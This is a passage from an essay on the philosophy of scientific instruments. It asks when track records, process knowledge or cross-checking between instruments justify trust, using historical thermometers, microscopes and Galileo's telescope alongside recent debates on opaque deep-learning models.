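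The left side is the odds after the readings, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before them. The last fraction compares how probable the readings are under each hypothesis. Above −38° the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so this fraction is 1 however many readings there are. An owner who starts out thinking *A* ten times as likely as *B* should still think so after a lifetime of readings in Naples.

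The third step concerns which new conditions matter. When a thermometer is taken from Naples to Siberia, the longitude, the language its owner hears and the cold are all new. Only the cold affects the reading, but the owner can't learn that from the thermometer's record. He can't treat every new condition as a reason for doubt, because every use is new in some way and he would never use the thermometer, but if he ignores them all, he will overlook the cold. Someone who knows that the thermometer works only while its mercury is liquid can ignore the longitude and worry about the cold.

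Some people conclude from this that users must know how an instrument works to be justified in trusting it at all. Others draw the weaker conclusion that users must know this to be justified in trusting it beyond the conditions in which it has been tested.

The strong conclusion requires a further premise besides the four steps, that trust is justified only if the user could tell when a relevant factor had changed. Goldman would reject this premise. A child who sees a dog in the garden couldn't tell if someone had replaced it with a very good model, but nobody has, and on his view she is justified in believing it is a dog. A process reliabilist can therefore accept all four steps and still reject the strong conclusion, and may also reject the weak one if the instrument happens to be reliable in the new conditions.

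A statistician who draws test cases at random from actual use can instead deny the second step for that instrument. If cameras and patients vary as much in the test as they do in the clinic, the factors that matter did not stay fixed. This reply fails when something changes that was the same in every test case.

The third step looks the most vulnerable because it contains the word "only". A traveller who knows no physics can hang an alcohol thermometer beside the mercury one and notice when they disagree, and an experimenter can vary one factor at a time and record which ones make a difference. Some critics would add that process knowledge is itself a record of past observations. The philosopher John Norton, who holds that facts about the particular subject justify each inductive inference, is closer to agreeing with the argument.

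### Duede on deep learning

The philosopher of science Eamon Duede makes a version of this argument about deep learning in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022). Deep learning is a way of building models from many layers of simple connected units. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. The makers then test the model on examples they held back.

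Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but he denies that past success alone can justify this reliance. He calls this kind of support "brute inductive".

The overall record of deep learning is unknown, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a reliable model have failed. Duede doesn't think that number would help us much in judging a particular model anyway, so he looks at how a single model does on its held-back examples. If the test is large and the model does well, he grants that it has an excellent record, but he still finds the record insufficient, for two reasons.

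One is underspecification. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the test but, as Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found in 2020, may behave very differently in use. This is the problem of hypotheses *A* and *B* again, except that the makers may have both models on the same computer. To discard the bad ones, they would need to know what rule each model has learned, and Duede says they generally can't.

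Duede's other reason is that real data often have "fat tails", meaning that extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. If a quantity follows a bell curve and lies within one unit of its central value half the time, it will be more than ten units away in about one in 65 billion cases. If it instead follows a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a fat-tailed one, it will be that far away in about one in 16. Even a test with many odd cases may leave out most kinds of odd case.

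Fat tails matter less than Duede suggests if the aim is just to find out how often a model is wrong, because the 3/*n* bound still holds for randomly chosen test cases. If one case in 16 is extreme, a random test of 1,600 cases will contain about 100 of them. Fat tails are a bigger problem when the size of the errors matters. The average of a thousand draws from a Cauchy distribution is no steadier than a single draw, so if errors behave like this, a model's average error in testing is a very poor guide to its average error in use.

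That leaves underspecification as the better argument, and it concerns uses that differ from the test. Duede concludes that scientists without access to a model's workings can't establish "the conditions and limits" within which they may trust it. This supports the weak conclusion well, but it gives less reason to doubt a model in a clinic whose patients resemble the test cases.

### Physically and theoretically mediated instruments

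Scientists trust many instruments for reasons other than their track records, and Duede asks whether the same reasons could justify trusting learned models. He divides instruments into two categories by what connects their outputs to the thing they measure.

A physically mediated instrument relies on a causal process in nature. Duede's main example is the Geiger counter, which detects ionising radiation. It contains a tube of inert gas with an electric field across it. A particle of radiation passing through knocks an electron off an atom of the gas. The field drives this electron into other atoms, freeing more electrons, which free still more. If each electron frees one other at every stage, 20 stages turn one electron into about a million, which is enough charge for the device to detect. So long as the field is strong enough, the charge must form, without anyone having to calculate anything.

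A theoretically mediated instrument relies on a procedure that people designed from principles they know. Duede's example is computer simulations. He argues that to trust such an instrument, scientists must know which principles the procedure uses and under what conditions those principles apply.

A simulation of cooling coffee shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the coffee is *x* degrees warmer than the room and cools at 0.05*x* degrees per minute. A simple simulation moves forward in steps of *h* minutes and multiplies *x* by (1 − 0.05*h*) at each step. If the coffee starts 60 degrees above room temperature, a simulation with one-minute steps puts it 21.5 degrees above after 20 minutes, close to the exact answer of 22.1. With 50-minute steps, the multiplier is −1.5, so the simulation puts the coffee 90 degrees below room temperature after one step and 135 degrees above it after two.

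A user with a thousand good results from one-minute steps has no warning that the numbers will grow instead of settling down whenever *h* is more than 40. Someone who knows the procedure can see this without running it. Here, knowing the procedure shows exactly where the instrument stops being reliable, which most records could not show.

Duede thinks that learned models fit neither category. Someone with enough time could do a model's calculations on paper, so its reliability doesn't come from any particular physical process. It doesn't come from known principles either. Scientists know all the arithmetic, which is mostly weighted sums passed from layer to layer, but they don't know what general rules about the world, if any, it expresses. They therefore can't work out when those rules stop applying.

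He adds that no direct causal connection runs from the world to the model's output. This seems hasty. When a program sorts photographs of moles, light from the skin reaches a camera, the camera produces numbers, and the numbers determine the answer. That path is as continuous as the one in a Geiger counter. But we lack a reason to expect the last step, from numbers to answer, to work the same way with a new kind of mole.

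### Trust before theory

Duede doesn't demand a theory for every instrument. People long used mercury thermometers because they had observed that mercury expanded as things got hotter. They ground lenses for centuries before anyone could explain how lenses focus light, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes without that explanation. Alchemists tested acids with litmus without knowing about pH.

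Duede argues that in such cases users need good reason to believe that a continuous physical process connects the instrument with what it measures. They also need to know its limits, which they can learn from experiments or theory. Within those limits, he says, reliable results are "out of our hands" because they depend on nature. For example, he says that mercury will always expand at the same rate when heated. Gmelin could have given much the same reason for trusting his thermometer in 1735.

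How far this concession weakens the general argument depends on how much someone must know to have process knowledge. If knowing that heat somehow pushes mercury up the tube is enough, then Gmelin had process knowledge, but it did not help him because he did not know that the process depended on the mercury staying liquid. The third step of the argument therefore needs a stricter definition of process knowledge.

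Suppose, then, that process knowledge means a decent theory of how mercury expands and freezes. Early users of thermometers didn't have one. But people had compared such thermometers with melting ice and boiling water many times, so it is hard to believe that none of these users was justified in trusting a reading on a mild day. The strong conclusion must therefore be rejected.

The weak conclusion is better supported, since the thermometer failed in cold that nobody had tested it in. But Duede's concession that experiments can establish an instrument's limits also means that the third step must drop the word "only". Braun had no theory that predicted mercury would freeze, and he never found the right freezing point, but anyone who heard of his experiment had a reason to be wary of a mercury thermometer in great cold.

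*Instruments in Scientific Practice* also notes that an instrument goes on giving the same readings after scientists change their theory of it, although they may then interpret those readings differently. For example, scientists took the −120° that Gmelin recorded at Yeniseisk as evidence of extraordinarily cold air until 1783, and afterwards as evidence that the mercury had frozen.

Scientists can establish a learned model's limits by experiment, as the alchemists did with litmus, but only to some extent. An alchemist who tested litmus in vinegar and in lemon juice could expect it to work in a mixture of the two, because the same chemistry was at work in both. Someone who has tested a model on two kinds of photograph has much less reason to expect it to handle a third kind in between. Experiments can replace theory only where an instrument's behaviour changes in a fairly orderly way from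 one condition to the next, and identifying those conditions takes some knowledge of the instrument.

### Epistemic opacity

Under Humphreys's definition, a process is epistemically opaque if even one element of it is unknown. In the 2009 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, opacity is relative to a time as well as a person. The same process can be opaque to its user and clear to its designer, or opaque to everyone in 1735 and clear to many people in 1785.

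By this standard nearly everything is opaque to nearly everyone, and Alvarado has objected that calling a technology opaque in this sense tells us almost nothing about it. One remedy is to allow for degrees of opacity, as Iñaki San Pedro proposes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A person who knows all but one of the relevant elements is plainly better off than one who knows none, but she may still be in trouble if the missing element changes. Gmelin knew a good deal about thermometers, and his knowledge would have seemed nearly complete to him because he did not know that mercury could freeze.

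Philosophers have tended to attribute opacity to the user's lack of skill or to the limits of human minds in general. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity has other sources. If so, training users better wouldn't always remove it.

Others emphasize speed. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) points out that neither the users nor the engineers of large language models, the learned models behind today's chatbots, can follow the steps to an output in real time. The same is true of a pocket calculator. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), argues that speed is irrelevant. People can check a fast calculation afterwards from the program's logs. The problem arises when checking would take longer than a human life, or when someone has checked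 every step and still can't see how the steps combine to produce the result.

Humphreys himself doesn't draw the strong conclusion from opacity. *Extending Ourselves* (Humphreys, 2004) compares computational methods to scientific instruments. Instruments extend what people can observe, simulations extend what they can do with mathematics, and human abilities are no longer the standard for judging either. In a passage that Creel quotes, Humphreys advises scientists to improve opaque models by trial and error, treating the path from model to solution as a black box. This is a sensible way to do science, but trial and error covers only the conditions that someone has tried, so it doesn't refute the weak conclusion.

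### Kinds of transparency

Creel thinks Humphreys gives up on transparency too early. She mentions physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, who have to discard all but 100 of the 600 million collisions they detect each second. Some of them dislike leaving the choice to a learned model whose reasons they can't see. The model's track record can miss its mistakes, because once a collision is discarded, nobody can check whether it should have been kept.

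She proposes that we stop treating transparency as all or nothing. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a program gets from input to output. Even the people who wrote a program may lack it. Climate models, for instance, grow over the years as scientists join separate models of oceans, clouds and ice, and programmers add patches that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. Eventually nobody can say exactly what rules the program follows.

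Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. For example, a programmer may use a ready-made function to compute an integral and give it a type of data that it handles in an unexpected way. The function then returns a wrong number without an error message. Even a programmer who knows the algorithm perfectly might never suspect the error.

Finally, run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware. Astronomers send up telescopes on balloons to measure faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that height, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, so the astronomers use protected circuits. A program that ran perfectly on the ground could go wrong on the balloon with its code unchanged. Reading the code would not reveal the error, because cosmic rays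 caused it.

Creel argues that each kind can exist without the others. This matters for the argument from undetected change because its third step refers to process knowledge as if it were one thing. Someone may know an instrument's process very well in one respect and learn nothing from that about the factor that will change.

One of Creel's cases comes close to illustrating the third step. Google researchers had a neural network that could recognise dumbbells in photographs, and they wanted to know how it recognised them. They started with an image of random noise and altered it step by step, keeping the changes that made the network rate it as more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells, but also forearms and biceps. The researchers suspected that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel thinks they would probably not have discovered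 this from the network's successes alone. That seems right, since relying on the arm would not cause errors in photographs that included one.

Still, a test with photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor could have exposed the problem too. The researchers would have had to think of that test first, and looking inside the network helped them see which test to run. The fix that Creel describes for problems like this is also fairly crude. Researchers usually retrain the network on better examples, such as dumbbells without arms, because they can't easily find the part that needs fixing.

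Methods of looking inside an instrument are also instruments, with domains of their own. LIME, a method Creel discusses, explains a single decision by fitting a much simpler model to the original model's behavior on similar inputs. It might explain a flu diagnosis by listing sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue, even though the original model may have weighed thousands of tiny factors and never used such a list. A doctor who relies on the explanation needs some reason to think it reflects how the model reached this diagnosis, and Duede reports that the field lacks settled principles for judging when such techniques are reliable.

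Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* turns this sort of worry into a general case against transparency. Durán argues that transparency leads to a regress and to bootstrapping, which usually means using a source to establish its own reliability, and should therefore play no part in justifying an algorithm's outputs. The regress is a fair objection to anyone who thinks an explanation needs no support, but it also applies to Durán's own reliability indicators. A LIME explanation that someone has tested on simple programs with known rules can add to the case for a model, even if it can't complete it.

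### Who has to understand the instrument

The philosopher Keith Lehrer distinguishes between whether an instrument is trustworthy and whether its user gains knowledge from it. Two people might read −20° on the same good thermometer and both correctly believe it, though only one of them understands thermometers. According to Lehrer, only that person knows that the information is correct, even though the thermometer is equally trustworthy for both.

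This version of the strong view is more plausible because it no longer denies that the ignorant reader has good information or is wise to act on it. Both readers would put on the same coat at a reading of −20°, but only the one who knows how the thermometer works would recognise −80° as a sign that the mercury has frozen.

But understanding an instrument may not require knowing how it works. A nurse who knows how long to leave a thermometer under a patient's tongue, and not to use it just after the patient has had a hot drink, understands it well enough for most purposes, even if she knows nothing about how liquids expand.

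Users often don't need to know how an instrument works if somebody else does. Duede makes a similar point about experts, noting that a physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and other mathematicians have checked the proof. The philosopher John Hardwig, whom Duede quotes, accepts such appeals to authority but says that the chain "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". By the same reasoning, a thermometer's owner can rely on its maker, and the maker on physicists. In Gmelin's time, the people at the end of the chain wrongly thought that mercury would never freeze. Duede objects that the chain for learned models ends with engineers who can't evaluate the model's reasons either, if it has any.

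Makers can also build what they know into the instrument. Baird (1998), in *Encapsulating Knowledge*, goes further and says that scientific instruments are themselves expressions of knowledge. Ending a mercury thermometer's scale at −38°, for example, protects a user who does not know that mercury freezes, a protection Hellant's thermometer lacked.

### Knowing how an instrument fails

Alvarado (2024) argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that no one can assess an artifact's reliability without looking at its internal features, including the nature and source of its errors. He thinks discussions of opacity have concentrated too much on how things work, and that opacity matters most when someone is trying to find out how a thing fails.

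The Geiger counter illustrates the difference. A person can understand the avalanche of electrons perfectly well and still expect the counter to click faster whenever there is more radiation. But after each avalanche the tube needs a short time to recover, perhaps a ten-thousandth of a second. In some tubes, a particle that arrives during the recovery isn't counted and also starts the recovery again. If *n* particles arrive per second at random and the recovery takes *τ* seconds, the counter registers about

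*m* = *n* e^(−*nτ*)

of them. With *τ* at 0.0001 seconds, it registers 99 out of 100 particles per second, which is excellent. It registers about 3,700 out of 10,000. At 100,000 per second it registers four or five, the same as it would beside a very weak source. A user whose record came entirely from weak sources could walk into a lethal room and see a reassuring number.

Knowing about the recovery time would save him, but so would a label that said "do not use near strong sources", which he could obey without understanding it. Alvarado's point therefore applies most strongly to whoever writes the label, and it supports a more modest demand than full transparency. Somebody has to know how the instrument goes wrong, and the user has to be able to recognise when one of those failures might apply. Even this is difficult, because a list of known failures doesn't cover the unknown ones.

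Users sometimes learn the details of a process only after they find a problem in its results. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps distant galaxies, ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. The results disagreed, which exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, although their colleagues had written both packages and anyone could read the code. The scientists then had to work through numerical details, such as the accuracy of the integration, to get the two packages to agree.

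## The view that instruments should be checked against one another

The scientists on the Dark Energy Survey could see that their two software packages gave different answers without knowing how either one worked. Some philosophers think comparing instruments can also justify relying on one, even when its users have no theory of how it works.

### Regnault's thermometers

Thermometers were hard to check because physicists had no independent way of telling which were right. NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book explain that nobody can see temperature, so people infer it from something they can see, such as the length of a thread of mercury. This requires a rule connecting length with temperature, but they can't test the rule without already knowing the temperature.

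The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, like Cavendish, tried to get round this by mixing hot and cold water. In 1772 he reported his results on a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water. In a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation, like Cavendish's, relied on the assumption that every degree takes the same amount of heat. In 1808 the chemist John Dalton objected that there was little use in mixing water until somebody had settled this point.

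Regnault wanted a test that didn't depend on any theory of heat, so he asked only whether thermometers of one type agreed with one another. A bath can have only one temperature at a given moment, so if two mercury thermometers in it give different readings, at least one of them is wrong.

Mercury thermometers failed this test because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Regnault compared thermometers made with four kinds of glass. When an air thermometer read 150 °C, their readings were all within 0.6 degrees of each other. When it read 350 °C, the one made with crystal glass read 360.5 °C and the one made with ordinary glass read 354 °C. The thermometers agreed perfectly at 0 °C and 100 °C, so using them to measure the weather would not have revealed the difference.

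Air thermometers, in which the pressure of enclosed air indicates the temperature, did much better. Regnault filled one with air about 30% denser than the air in another, and the two never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to 340 °C. This agreement did not extend to all gases. At 320 °C, a thermometer containing a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees.

Regnault still used mercury thermometers, which his own results had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in his instrument's thin tubes. NYU's notes justify this on the grounds that the tubes held very little of the air and that mercury and air thermometers agreed well at moderate temperatures. That seems right, since an instrument can be accurate enough for a small correction even if it isn't accurate enough to be the standard.

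Mapping Ignorance points out that Regnault had not proved the air thermometer correct, since one can always think of something else to vary. Disagreement between two thermometers shows that at least one is wrong, but two that agree may both be wrong by the same amount. If two types of thermometer had each passed the test but disagreed with each other, Regnault's criterion could not have decided between them.

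### Microscopes that work on different principles

Agreement between instruments seems more impressive when they have little in common. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes small dots, called dense bodies, that appear in blood platelets under a low-power electron microscope. They could be part of the cell, or the microscope could be producing them. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artifacts of the microscope.

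The experimenters put slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with the electron microscope, then stained them and photographed them with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the stained material gives off. The letters let them find the same part of the same cell in both pictures, and the dots were in exactly the same places. After looking at the pictures for five minutes, Skaer knew he had been wrong.

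Sending electrons through a specimen and making it fluoresce are almost completely unrelated processes. Hacking says it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern. As a rough illustration, suppose a picture has 100 places where a dot could appear and ten of them contain one. The dots can be arranged in about 17 trillion ways, so if each microscope placed its ten dots at random, the chance of a match would be about one in 17 trillion. Two thermometers that agree to the nearest degree provide much weaker evidence, because a broken thermometer might easily show the right number by luck.

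Hacking thinks theory plays a fairly small part in this kind of trust. People need theory to make a microscope, he says, but not to use one, and few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. People believed much of what they saw through microscopes, often rightly, before the physicist Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how the instruments form images. When physicists later changed their explanation of the field emission microscope's pictures of molecules from absorption to diffraction, they continued to trust the pictures.

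However, the argument from coincidence relies on some process knowledge, because someone has to know that the two microscopes work in unrelated ways. A person who knew nothing about either machine could not tell whether the second picture was an independent check or just repeated the first one's mistake. The knowledge required is much less than a full theory of either microscope, but more than a record of their outputs.

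The two pictures also showed the same slices, so any dots created by slicing the platelets or fixing them to the grid would have appeared in both. So the experiment supports Hacking's conclusion that the electron microscope did not produce the dots, but it can't rule out every other way they might be spurious.

Some critics object to the form of Hacking's argument. They think he infers that the dots are real because this would best explain why the pictures match (Toon 2014, *Empiricism for cyborgs*). The philosopher Bas van Fraassen rejects inferences of this kind. He thinks we may suspend judgement about anything we can't observe with our unaided senses. He compares the image in a microscope to a rainbow, which everybody can point to and photograph even though there is no coloured arch in the sky.

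The rainbow comparison is less convincing for the metal grid than for the dots. The makers of the grid draw it with pen and ink at a large size, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. A dozen kinds of microscope all show the letters that they drew. People know what the image should look like before they see it, so checking it against the drawing is a form of calibration. Van Fraassen could still refuse to believe that the shrinking had worked, but he would have to doubt a manufacturing process that people can mostly follow with their own eyes.

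### Galileo's telescope

The first telescope users had no established instrument to check their telescopes against, only their eyes. Humphreys argues that the eyes can be enough to start with. When people can observe the same things with an instrument and with their unaided senses, they can check whether the two agree, and agreement gives them some reason to trust the instrument a little beyond the range of their senses.

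Galileo's telescope was a tube with a convex lens at one end and a concave lens at the other. According to Intellectual Mathematics' *The telescope*, he had one with 8x magnification about a month after first hearing of the device, and he eventually reached about 16x. He built it by trial and error, so he couldn't defend it by explaining how it worked (Schuster 2020).

On Earth, people could check Galileo's telescope directly. *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus, 2003), drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, describes how Galileo could point the telescope at a distant building from a balcony. Anyone could look through it, note a detail, and then go closer to see whether the detail was there. The telescope also let people with ordinary eyesight see things that only the sharp-eyed could see without it. After such tests in northern Italy, nobody worried that the telescope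 might not work in London or Amsterdam. *The Spyglass and the Astronomer*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that the Venetians immediately asked for 16 more.

In 1610 Galileo announced that Jupiter had four moons. He had seen three or four points of light near the planet. According to *Experience Generalized* (2025), he noticed at once that they lay in a straight line. After further observations, he concluded that they were circling Jupiter.

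Galileo's critics had good reasons to hesitate. Nobody could travel to Jupiter to check what the telescope showed, and scholars of the time generally believed that the heavens were unchanging and quite unlike the Earth. If so, the telescope's success with buildings in Venice was little evidence of how well it would work on planets. Martin Horky, who was there when Galileo demonstrated the telescope in Bologna that April, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonders on Earth but deceived in the sky, where it showed some single stars as double.

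Horky was hostile to Galileo, but the difficulty was real. When the eye shows one star and the telescope shows two, the telescope may have separated two stars that the eye blurs together, or it may have added one. We can't tell which from the observation alone. Another problem was that, for a while, some of the new sights seemed to appear only in Galileo's own telescopes.

Magnus, following Kitcher, describes several checks that helped to answer the critics. One was to look for overlap in the sky itself, where sharp-eyed observers could make out some faint things that other people needed a telescope to see. This tested the telescope on the heavens without anyone having to leave the ground. (Hacking says that a very small number of people can apparently see even Jupiter's moons with the naked eye.)

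Galileo also argued against the supposed boundary between Earth and sky by listing changes in the heavens. Some of the evidence for change did not depend on telescopes, since Kepler and the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had both seen new stars with the naked eye. This mattered because a critic who distrusted the telescope would hardly accept telescopic evidence that the instrument was suitable for studying the sky.

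Finally, Galileo distributed telescopes to other people, and their observations became more and more consistent. This was a good test for flaws in a particular lens, since the same flaw was unlikely to occur in every lens. It was a weaker test for flaws in the design, which all the telescopes shared. But a design flaw should have put spots of light next to other bright objects too, and such spots would be unlikely to go round Jupiter in a regular way.

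Hacking mentions that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend used this episode to argue that great science advances by propaganda as much as by reason. Galileo was good at publicity, but a telescope that showed moons that didn't exist would probably have failed these checks.

### The Galilean strategy

Kitcher turned Galileo's defence into a general argument in *Real Realism* (2001) and called it the Galilean strategy. In Magnus's reconstruction, it goes roughly like this:

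1. A method gives correct answers wherever people can check them independently, right up to the blurred edge of what they can check.
2. The reasons people have for thinking that this edge makes a difference to the method are mistaken.
3. So the method also gives correct answers beyond the edge.

People can repeat the strategy to study things far too small to see. A light microscope can be checked against the naked eye where their ranges overlap, and an electron microscope can then be checked against the light microscope in the same way. But each step adds doubt. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all five are sound is only about 77%.

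Magnus likes the strategy but thinks it puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Lacking a good reason to expect failure beyond the conditions where a method has been checked doesn't give us a reason to expect success. He therefore adds the premise that there is some significant positive reason to think the method's success carries over. People had such a reason in the case of London and Venice, because travelling doesn't seem to change how light behaves.

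Magnus suggests starting with the fact that an instrument is the same object in both cases. A microscope is made of the same glass and metal whether it is pointing at the date on a penny or at a single-celled animal. He thinks the case is weaker for Kitcher's main use of the strategy, which is to argue that scientific theories that predict successfully are probably true. Theories aren't made of anything, so no shared material connects the successful theories that people can check with those they can't. In *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, Suárez (2009) also accepts the strategy as a reason to believe in unobservable things, but denies that it shows our representations of them match reality.

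Magnus is right to ask for a positive reason, but being the same object is a rather poor one. Gmelin's thermometer was the same object in mild weather and in the Siberian winter, when it failed because its mercury froze. Someone following the Galilean strategy in the 1730s would have trusted it, even with the extra premise. A better reason would be evidence that whatever the instrument depends on stays the same in the new conditions. That evidence might come from process knowledge, or from a different instrument that people already have reason to trust in those conditions.

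### Bovens and Hartmann's model

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, use probability theory to work out how much agreement should raise someone's confidence. They imagine a researcher who doesn't know whether an instrument works. They assume that a working instrument is always right and that a broken one gives positive and negative results at random, regardless of the truth.

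Let *h* be the probability that the hypothesis is true before the test, *r* the probability that the instrument works, and *a* the probability that a broken instrument gives a positive result. In the simplest version, where the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, a positive result can come about in three ways:

- The hypothesis is true and the instrument works, with probability *hr*.
- The hypothesis is true and a broken instrument happens to give a positive result, with probability *ha*(1 − *r*).
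- The hypothesis is false and a broken instrument happens to give a positive result, with probability (1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *r*).

The hypothesis is true in the first two cases. Dividing their combined probability by the total for all three gives the probability of the hypothesis after a positive result:

P = *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)).

With *h* and *a* both at 0.5, this probability is 90% if *r* is 0.8 and 70% if *r* is 0.4. So an instrument that is probably broken can still provide some support.

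The researcher can now get a second positive result, either by using the same instrument again or by using another one that is equally likely to work but whose faults are independent. The model gives these results for *h* = 0.5:

| Chance that an instrument works (*r*) | Chance that a broken one gives a positive result (*a*) | After one positive result | After two from the same instrument | After one from each of two independent instruments |
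|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 90.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 70.0% | 78.6% | 84.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 77.8% | 96.3% | 92.5% |

In the first two rows, the independent instrument is the better choice, as most people would expect. In the last row, repeating the test with the same instrument is better. Bovens and Hartmann prove that repeating is better whenever 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. The researcher begins with little faith in the instrument, but a broken one would seldom give a positive result, let alone two in a row. Two positive results are therefore strong evidence that this instrument works, and if it works, the hypothesis is true.

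This result depends on a broken instrument giving a new random answer each time, but many real faults aren't random. A thermometer with its scale printed two degrees too high will be two degrees out on every reading, so repeating the reading won't expose the problem. Repetition is therefore probably worth less for most physical instruments than the table suggests.

A second positive result can even lower confidence in a hypothesis if the same instrument was used to test a different prediction. Suppose a chemist doubts a kind of test strip that is supposed to turn blue only in certain substances. If it turns blue in one liquid and then in another where a positive result was unlikely, she may start to think it turns blue in everything.

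Bovens and Hartmann also consider calibration. An archaeologist who is unsure of a dating technique can try it on objects that have their dates carved into them. If there are none, she can compare her technique with another that she trusts more. Suppose an instrument with *r* = 0.4 has given one positive result, raising the probability of the hypothesis to 70%. The researcher then tests it alongside a calibrating instrument that has an 80% chance of working. They are tested on two further cases, each with an even chance of being positive. Broken instruments again give positive results half the time. If both instruments give positive results in both cases, the probability of the original hypothesis rises to 84.7%.

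If she uses a different calibrating instrument for each case, it rises to only 84.2%. The difference is tiny, but it is the reverse of the pattern for repeated tests, where independent instruments usually do better. A single calibrating instrument does better here because agreeing twice also makes it more trustworthy. Bovens and Hartmann find that one calibrating instrument does better than two for ordinary values, while two do better when the calibrating instruments are already very likely to work or the positive results are surprising.

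Agreement during calibration can also make the hypothesis less probable. If each of the two cases had only a 10% chance of being positive, the same four positive results would lower the hypothesis's probability from 70% to 64%, because it would then be quite likely that both instruments were broken and had agreed by luck.

The model can also include process knowledge. A theory that makes it more probable that the instrument works raises *r*, which always strengthens the support from a positive result if the theory is independent of the hypothesis. If the two are connected, a small gain in *r* can leave the hypothesis with less support than before. This could matter when physicists use parts of a theory to analyse the data they are testing it with.

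### When instruments share an error

The 98.8% figure assumes that the two instruments are independent. If they always break together, and always give the same answer when broken, the second positive result adds nothing and the probability stays at 90%, even if a hundred such instruments agree. Bovens and Hartmann themselves note that agreement counts for nothing if an instrument is accurately measuring something other than what its users think.

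Early microscopes, for example, shared several defects, such as focusing red and blue light at different points, so a second microscope of the same kind was not much of a check on the first. Hacking reports that people were still seriously debating in the 1860s whether the globules they saw in living material were really there, when in fact they were artefacts of the instrument. The French anatomist Xavier Bichat had refused to allow microscopes in his laboratory in 1800, and Hacking thinks this was perfectly sensible at the time.

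For the same reason, the agreement among mercury thermometers across Siberia, which had impressed Watson, was weak evidence that their readings were correct. Two computer programs that sort photographs of skin moles may also agree on a wrong answer because their makers trained them on the same mislabelled pictures.

Users can try to avoid shared errors by choosing instruments that depend on different things, but they need to know what each instrument depends on. They can also look at past errors, which doesn't require a theory of the instruments. If two instruments have usually gone wrong on different occasions, their faults are probably fairly independent. But that is evidence only about the conditions in which the errors occurred. An alcohol thermometer and a mercury thermometer might go wrong separately for years and then both break in a furnace.

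### Where the overlap ends

Comparison also requires at least two instruments that work in the same conditions. Someone who takes an instrument into a new domain may have nothing to compare it with. Unaided sight is no help with objects too small to see, and *Experience Generalized* argues that it is a poor standard anyway, because people are prone to visual illusions.

Sometimes several instruments can be compared in the new conditions. Pouillet measured severe cold in the 1830s with air thermometers, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple. According to NYU's notes, the readings of all three changed in proportion to one another from the freezing point of water down to the temperature of a paste containing dry ice. None of them had been proven accurate in such cold, but it would have been odd for air, alcohol and an electric current all to err in the same way. This gave Pouillet good grounds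 for trusting them at those temperatures, though not at lower ones.

Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 °C. His comparison of air at different densities stopped at about 340 °C, so it couldn't show whether two air thermometers would still agree in a furnace at 1,000 °C.

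## Which past uses count as evidence for the next one

A furnace clearly lay outside the range of Regnault's comparisons, but it is often harder to tell which past uses of an instrument bear on the next one. Suppose a clinic's program for sorting photographs of moles has been right in 950 of 1,000 uses. The next photograph shows the sole of a foot and comes from a new camera. The program got 30 of the 40 earlier photographs of feet right, and 196 of the 200 earlier photographs from the new camera. Only two earlier photographs showed feet and came from the new camera, and the program got both right. So its success rate on similar photographs is 95%, 75%, 98% or 100%, depending on which photographs count as similar.

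Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is a difficulty for process reliabilism because all four figures measure the reliability of the same process, described in more or less detail. Statisticians face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next output is correct. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised them to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. Here that probably means the 40 feet, but his advice doesn't settle whether 40 is enough, or whether the part of the body matters more than the camera.

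### Buijsman's case for a smaller range

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, examines the problem using machine-learning models, because their makers usually publish a success rate. He imagines someone who can't see an image and has only the model's answer, such as "this image contains a dog". In testing, the model was right more than 90% of the time. But if every possible image counts, almost every such model is unreliable, because a great many possible images are just static and most models can't answer "I don't know".

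Counting only realistic pictures doesn't solve the problem. Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested a model on vehicles in various positions. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter with 100% confidence when they were the right way up. But it classified the scooter as a parachute when it was tipped back on its rear wheel, an overturned school bus as a snowplough, and an overturned fire engine as a bobsled. Across all possible poses, it misclassified the vehicles 97% of the time.

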